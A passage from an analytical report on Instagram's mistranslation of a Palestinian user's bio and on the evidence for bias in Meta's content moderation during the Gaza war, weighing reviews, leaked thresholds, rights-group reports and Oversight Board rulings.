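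Catching the error depended on testing texts like this one. A tester could combine 200 nationalities with 20 common Arabic phrases, each with and without a flag emoji, to make 200 × 20 × 2 = 8,000 short texts. Software could translate these after every update and search the results for words about violence. If "terrorists" appeared after "Palestinian" but not after "Norwegian", the test would expose the bias as well as the error. Meta's researchers built a similar test in 2022, but for translation out of English.

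Such a test is easy to design in hindsight, and Nicholas was unsure how much of this Meta could have prevented and how much "comes with the territory" of running a global platform. But a nationality, a flag and a stock phrase are not an obscure combination. Feteih writes that Meta employees from the affected communities found and reported both the bio error and the stickers, and argues that their reports can't replace proper testing before release.

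A warning label, which Al Sharou recommends, would not have helped much here. Anyone who pressed "See translation" already knew they were reading a translation, and a general notice about errors would not have shown them that this one was wrong. Labels are more useful where translations appear automatically, because readers may take them for the original. Meta (2025) has since put "Translated with Meta AI" on dubbed reels, Instagram's short videos.

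Al Sharou also wants a button for reporting harmful translations to a human team, since Facebook let users rate a translation but not report it. The button could have helped only after release, but it might have shortened the three hours or more that the fault lasted. Many errors could still go unreported, because people who need a translation usually can't judge it and those who know both languages seldom read it. Readers could rate the translation that led to the 2017 arrest through a link beneath it.

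Showing authors the translation first would deal with part of that problem. Instagram's *Expanding Translations to More Languages to Help You Reach Bigger Audiences* says creators can preview and approve translated reels before sharing them. A similar preview for bios could have shown the owner the word "terrorists" before other users saw it. The preview would fail if the owner couldn't read the target language, or if a later update changed the translation.

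The disclosures Bhatia called for would not have prevented the error either. They could have helped in fixing it, because, as Nicholas told 404 Media, the right fix depends on where in the data any bias lies.

### Legal responsibility

The EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties of transparency and accountability on platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Instagram. Al Sharou points out that such laws focus on what users post and largely overlook how translation can change it. She would add a duty to evaluate translation quality in each language, human review of high-risk content, and accessible ways to report harm. An evaluation duty could have led Meta to run a test that caught this error before release. But Meta could also have met that duty with a good average score for Arabic, which would not have revealed the error.

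It is even less clear who is liable for the damage. Al Sharou cites earlier research that found liability for machine mistranslation unresolved, because software can't be liable and the law is ambiguous about both users and providers. In practice, the risk has fallen on users. Thai police told a newspaper that they were investigating people who had intentionally shared the wrong translation of the royal post. Slator quotes another newspaper's warning that many offences under Thailand's computer crime law carry strict liability, so prosecutors need not prove intent. In the West Bank, police questioned the man who had written "good morning". No report describes a similar consequence for anyone whose bio Instagram mistranslated in 2023.

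## Evidence on bias in Meta's moderation during the Gaza war

Meta's moderation systems score what users have posted and may then remove it, hide it or show it to fewer people, while the software behind "See translation" writes new text. Critics often treated mistranslation and moderation as one problem. Human Rights Watch's *Meta's Broken Promises* (2023) calls the bio mistranslation "censorship", although Instagram left the bio in place.

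Far more public evidence exists about Meta's moderation than about the translation error. Almost none of it includes how often Meta restricted harmless posts on each side, the figure that would best show unequal treatment.

### The review of May 2021

The most detailed outside review of Meta's moderation of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict predates the war. In 2021 the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, called for an independent examination. Meta commissioned one from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility, or BSR (Meta, 2022). The review covered only May 2021, when protests over evictions in East Jerusalem escalated into fighting between Israel and Hamas. BSR interviewed Meta staff and affected users, examined individual cases and saw internal data.

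BSR found that Meta wrongly removed more Arabic posts than Hebrew posts per user, and that it more often left up Hebrew posts that broke its rules. One reason was that Meta had a classifier, a model that scores how likely a post or comment is to break a rule, for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. Meta had also lost Hebrew-speaking moderators just before the crisis. It wrongly removed some Israelis' posts or restricted their accounts too.

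The Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than for other dialects. They were trained on the decisions of human reviewers, who did not always understand the dialect, so they probably reproduced the reviewers' mistakes.

BSR found no intentional bias, which it defined as deliberately treating some people differently from others. It did find unintentional bias, where neutral-looking rules affected people unequally. Meta's policy on "dangerous organisations" relies heavily on US terrorism lists, which include Hamas. Because Hamas also governed Gaza, Palestinians could break the rule by praising their local government, and the penalties were unusually steep. Meta also hid #AlAqsa from search results after a contractor's employee copied a term from a US Treasury list that included the Al-Aqsa Brigade, an armed group. People were using the hashtag for the Al-Aqsa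 Mosque, one of Islam's holiest sites.

BSR says its report is not an audit, and it had no data on how often Arabic and Hebrew posts actually broke the rules. Its per-user comparison shows that mistakes fell more heavily on Arabic speakers, but without that data it can't show how much of the gap came from less accurate moderation. If Meta removed 20 posts per 100 Arabic speakers and 10 per 100 Hebrew speakers, and 10% of the removals in each language were wrong, there would be two wrongful removals per 100 Arabic speakers and one per 100 Hebrew speakers, even though Meta's decisions to remove posts were equally accurate in both languages.

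BSR made 21 recommendations. In September 2023, weeks before the war, Meta (2023) marked the recommendation on working Hebrew classifiers as "Complete". Meta (2024) reported that it had replaced its ban on "praise" of dangerous organisations with a narrower one on "glorification". In November 2024, more than a year into the war, Meta introduced a system for sending Arabic posts to moderators who know the dialect.

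In its final update, Meta (2025) counts 16 recommendations as fully implemented. Four of those describe things Meta was already doing before the review, and its definition of "complete" includes partial implementation. In a 2024 joint letter, ARTICLE 19's *Israel and Palestine*, rights groups had called Meta's response insufficient, particularly on hostile speech in Hebrew.

### Lower thresholds for Palestinians

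*Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments*, the Wall Street Journal article that reported the hallucination finding, also reported that Meta deliberately treated Palestinian comments differently. Meta normally hid a comment as hateful only if its systems were at least 80% certain that it broke the rules. When hateful comments surged after 7 October, Meta halved this confidence threshold to 40% across much of the Middle East. The comments kept coming, especially from the Palestinian territories, according to a Meta manager. Meta then cut the threshold to 25%, but only there.

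| Score of the comment | Usual threshold, 80% | Wider region, 40% | Palestinian territories, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Shown | Shown | Hidden |
| 50% | Shown | Hidden | Hidden |
| 85% | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |

Meta would hide a comment with a score of 30% if it came from the West Bank but not if it came from Israel. If the scores were accurate probabilities, seven out of ten comments with that score would break no rule.

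The thresholds also imply a judgement about which mistake is worse. Let p be the probability that a comment breaks the rules, L the harm of leaving up a comment that does, and H the harm of hiding one that doesn't. Hiding the comment does less expected harm than leaving it up when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × H. The two are equal when H/L = p/(1 − p), which is 4 at a threshold of 80%, so wrongly hiding a comment counts as four times as bad as missing a hateful one. At 25% the ratio is one third, so missing a hateful comment counts as three times as bad as hiding a harmless one. Meta may not have chosen its thresholds this way, but lowering them from 80% to 25% cut the implied ratio by a factor of 12.

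The 25% threshold is the strongest evidence of unequal treatment because Meta set it by location, and the evidence does not depend on which users came forward. BSR's finding of no intentional bias does not rebut it, since BSR examined moderation in 2021. The threshold arguably meets BSR's definition of intentional bias, although Meta may have had no hostile motive.

According to Ynetnews, Meta argued that more comments from Palestinians broke the rules, so it needed a lower threshold to get the same results as elsewhere. This argument is serious because a single threshold would have left more hateful comments visible from the places that produced more of them, harming the people they targeted. The Journal, as quoted by the Office of Elizabeth Warren, also noted that Meta had used similar emergency measures before, including during the 2021 US Capitol riot.

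But the lower threshold penalized harmless commenters for what other people in the same place had written. If the classifiers' scores are accurate, a comment with a score of 30% is also no more likely to be hateful in a place where hateful comments are common. If the scores were inaccurate for Palestinian Arabic, as BSR suspected, and Meta used the same classifiers to count hateful comments instead of having people check them, it may have overestimated how common hateful comments were.

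### The Hebrew classifier

Soon after 7 October, Meta admitted internally that it was not using its Hebrew hostile speech classifier on Instagram comments because it had too little data, according to the Middle East Institute. The September update was correct that Meta had launched a Hebrew classifier. But without classifier scores to compare with the threshold, lowering it in Israel may have done little about hostile Hebrew comments on Instagram.

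Further documents leaked in 2024. The Guardian's *Meta struggles with moderation in Hebrew, according to ex-employee and internal documents* (2024) describes a system in which experts recheck moderation decisions and produce an accuracy score for each language. The system covered Arabic, but Meta had declared such scoring "unfeasible" for some Hebrew decisions because it lacked translations. A former employee attributed this to a shortage of reviewers who knew Hebrew. Meta replied that it had several ways of measuring accuracy in Hebrew, including checks by Hebrew-speaking reviewers.

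The former employee thought the gap could lead to over-enforcement of Arabic. The documents support the weaker conclusion that Meta, by checking Hebrew less, would miss more mistakes in Hebrew, whether it was removing too much or too little. As a result, Meta may also lack comparable accuracy figures for the two languages.

### What users reported

Human Rights Watch asked social media users in English, Arabic and Hebrew to send evidence of censorship. It received 1,285 reports by 28 November 2023 and excluded those that lacked evidence, were off topic or might incite violence or hatred. That left 1,050 cases from more than 60 countries, of which 1,049 involved peaceful support for Palestine and one involved support for Israel.

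That ratio doesn't measure bias, because people who already believed Meta was silencing Palestinians had more reason to answer, and Human Rights Watch says its cases do not necessarily reflect the overall distribution of censorship. It nevertheless calls the censorship "systemic and global", a stronger claim than a collection of complaints can support.

The individual cases are more informative. Instagram cited its nudity rules when it removed pictures of a dead man holding his dead daughter, although both were clothed. Meta also repeatedly deleted comments such as "Ceasefire Now" under its spam rules, which it cited most often in these cases. Unless the screenshots are misleading, these removals were plainly mistakes. In over 300 cases, users also showed that they could not appeal.

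Only 27 of the cases Human Rights Watch received were in languages other than English, so neither poor software for Palestinian Arabic nor a threshold that applied only in the Palestinian territories can explain most of the cases. Broad rules and crude spam filters are more likely causes.

*The Platformicide of Palestine* (Cristiano, 2026), a study for the Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh, analyses the larger collection of complaints, 3,520 that users submitted to the group between 2021 and 2025. About 55% of them are from before 7 October 2023. The researchers could identify which rule Meta had applied in only 1,144 cases. In 57% of those, Meta had applied its policy on dangerous organisations, which fits BSR's concern about that policy.

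Screenshots showed both the offending post and Meta's decision in only 620 cases, so in most of the others the researchers had little evidence for judging whether Meta was right. Meta's own reversals are better evidence. It restored content or accounts in 926 cases, or 26% of the total, after 7amleh intervened. Elsewhere in the study, however, the researchers count 17 restorations before 7 October and 330 after, a total of 347 rather than 926, so their claim of a steep rise needs caution.

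Cristiano acknowledges that the data can't show whether Meta is more likely to wrongly restrict Palestinian content than other content. The study still describes the result as "intentional erasure", but users' complaints are weak evidence of Meta's intentions. Until July 2024, Meta treated "shaheed", an Arabic word often translated as "martyr", as praise whenever people applied it to anyone on its list of dangerous individuals. Complaints involving the word fell after Meta dropped this blanket ban. There were only 17 such cases in total, but the pattern suggests that a written rule, not a malfunction, caused these restrictions.

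### Hidden flags and reduced reach

The mistranslated bio included a Palestinian flag emoji, which Instagram also moderated in comments. Human Rights Watch reviewed a comment made up entirely of Palestinian flags that Instagram had warned "may be hurtful to others". Meta's spokesperson Andy Stone told The Intercept that the company hid the flag only in "offensive" contexts that broke its rules, and that it did not apply a different standard to it. A comment containing only flags has little context of its own, although the post it appears under may provide some. Posting other countries' flags under the same posts would have tested whether Meta applied the same standard to them.

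Several hundred people told Human Rights Watch that Meta had shadow banned them. Some sent before-and-after screenshots showing a sharp fall in views after they began posting about Palestine, or showed that their accounts no longer appeared in searches. Many others relied on what Human Rights Watch called a "hunch". Views can fall for other reasons, such as followers losing interest, so a drop doesn't prove that Meta caused it.

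Meta reduces the reach of some posts without telling the users who posted them. BSR noted that the company notified users when it made their accounts harder to find in searches, but not when it placed their posts lower in feeds. On 13 October 2023, Meta announced that it would be quicker to stop recommending posts that might break its rules. It told Human Rights Watch that such temporary measures could inadvertently limit harmless content, and that users outside the EU could not appeal when it reduced a post's reach.

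Meta blamed one drop in reach on a bug affecting Stories that re-shared other posts. It said the bug affected users worldwide, whatever they posted about, and had been fixed by 18 October. Even so, the bug could have affected people posting about Gaza more if they re-shared more than others. BSR linked similar complaints from May 2021 partly to two Instagram glitches and partly to a deliberate limit on all heavily re-shared content. The Stories bug can't explain all the complaints in 2023, because users kept reporting reduced reach after the fix.

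Ferras Hamad, a Palestinian-American engineer who had worked on machine learning at Meta, sued the company in California in June 2024. He alleged that Meta had fired him for trying to fix faults that suppressed Palestinians' Instagram posts. Meta said it had dismissed him for breaking its rules on access to data. His complaint gives only one side of the dispute, but a lawsuit like this could make internal records public.

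### Takedown requests from Israel

Governments can ask Meta, without a court order, to remove posts that they say break its rules, and Meta doesn't tell users that a government was involved. Human Rights Watch reports that Israel's Cyber Unit made 5,990 requests to social media companies in 2021, about 90% of them concerning Facebook and Instagram, and that the companies complied with 82%. Meta's published figures for that year showed only 291 restrictions in Israel, because they covered only content that broke local law.

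In April 2025, Drop Site News' *Leaked Data Reveals Massive Israeli Campaign To Remove Pro-Palestine Posts on Facebook* reported that Meta had complied with 94% of Israel's requests. According to 7amleh's *Meta Must End The Systematic Censorship Of Palestinian Content Globally* (2025), this led to over 90,000 immediate removals since 7 October 2023, while automated systems acted on tens of millions of other posts. These last two figures deserve different weight because the 90,000 are posts Meta removed in response to requests, while the larger figure depends on how many later automated decisions one attributes to those requests.

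A compliance rate of 94% could mean that Meta deferred to Israel, or that Israel mostly reported posts that broke the rules. Outsiders would need to see a sample of the posts, and Meta's compliance rates for other governments, to tell which. According to an article reposted by the campaign site Palestina Komitee, some later requests targeted posts expressing outrage at an Israeli minister's storming of the Al-Aqsa Mosque. If that is accurate, at least some requests concerned political speech. BSR had recommended that Meta publish the number of such requests, and Meta still listed this as "in progress" in December 2025.

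### The Senate and the Oversight Board

In December 2023, Warren sent Meta a letter that cited the bio mistranslation and asked how many posts from the region it had removed in Arabic, Hebrew and English. A second letter, in March 2024, described Meta's answer (Office of Elizabeth Warren, 2024). Meta said it had "removed or marked as disturbing" over 2.2 million pieces of content in Hebrew and Arabic in the nine days after the attack, or about 240,000 a day. It did not give separate figures for each language, or for removals and warnings. The total therefore indicates the scale of Meta's moderation, but not whether it was biased.

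Meta also confirmed that it had lowered the confidence level for automatic action, but did not mention the lower threshold for the Palestinian territories. The second letter asked for removals as a share of all posts, and for the percentage of Arabic posts from Palestine that Meta had wrongly removed and then reinstated on appeal. Those figures would help, but many people never appeal. A better test would be for independent reviewers who know each language to recheck a random sample of decisions.

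In December 2023, the Oversight Board used a faster procedure for the first time to examine two removals. An Instagram video appeared to show the aftermath of a strike near Al-Shifa hospital in Gaza, and a Facebook video appeared to show a woman being kidnapped in the 7 October attack. Automated systems had removed both after Meta lowered its thresholds, and human moderators later restored them, according to The Forward's *Meta inappropriately removed content related to Israel-Hamas war, oversight board concludes*. The Board overturned both original removals. Board member Khaled Mansour objected that software had decided both the removal and a user's appeal with no human review, Quartz reports.

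Two selected cases can't establish an error rate, but they show that lower thresholds could silence people documenting Israeli as well as Palestinian suffering. In *Posts That Include "From the River to the Sea"* (September 2024), the Oversight Board also ruled that three Facebook posts containing the slogan had not broken Meta's rules. Human Rights Watch had found that Meta repeatedly removed comments with the slogan as spam, which again suggests a fault in enforcement rather than a ban on the phrase.

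### Meta's defence and the opposite complaint

Meta denies deliberately suppressing anyone's voice and says it applies its policies equally around the world. The evidence supports Meta most strongly on intent. BSR found no hostility towards any group in the teams it examined, US law limits how Meta can deal with listed terrorist organisations, and moderators faced up to ten times their usual caseload on peak days in May 2021. Human Rights Watch acknowledges that Meta allows a significant amount of pro-Palestinian expression and criticism of Israel. But the claim of equal treatment is hard to reconcile with the 25% threshold, unless Meta means only that the rules are worded the same everywhere, not that it enforces them equally readily.

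Others complain that Meta removes too little. Organisations that monitor antisemitism told BSR that Meta had failed to detect clearly antisemitic posts in May 2021. BSR could not verify their data, but it thought that Meta's moderators lacked the necessary cultural knowledge and that its policy staff lacked some of the languages they needed. These complaints and the Palestinian ones can both be true, because a company can delete harmless posts about Gaza and also miss attacks on Jews, especially if it relies on software that handles context badly.

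Meta's attempts to remove more hate speech can also lead it to remove legitimate political speech. In July 2024 the company said it would remove attacks on "Zionists" where the word stood for Jews or Israelis and came with dehumanising comparisons, calls for harm or denials of their existence. Cristiano warns that moderators may mistake criticism of Zionism as a political ideology for hatred of Jews.

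BSR had recommended that Meta track how much content attacks particular groups, including antisemitic and Islamophobic posts. This data would have helped to test both complaints. Meta dropped the idea in 2025, citing limited resources and other priorities.
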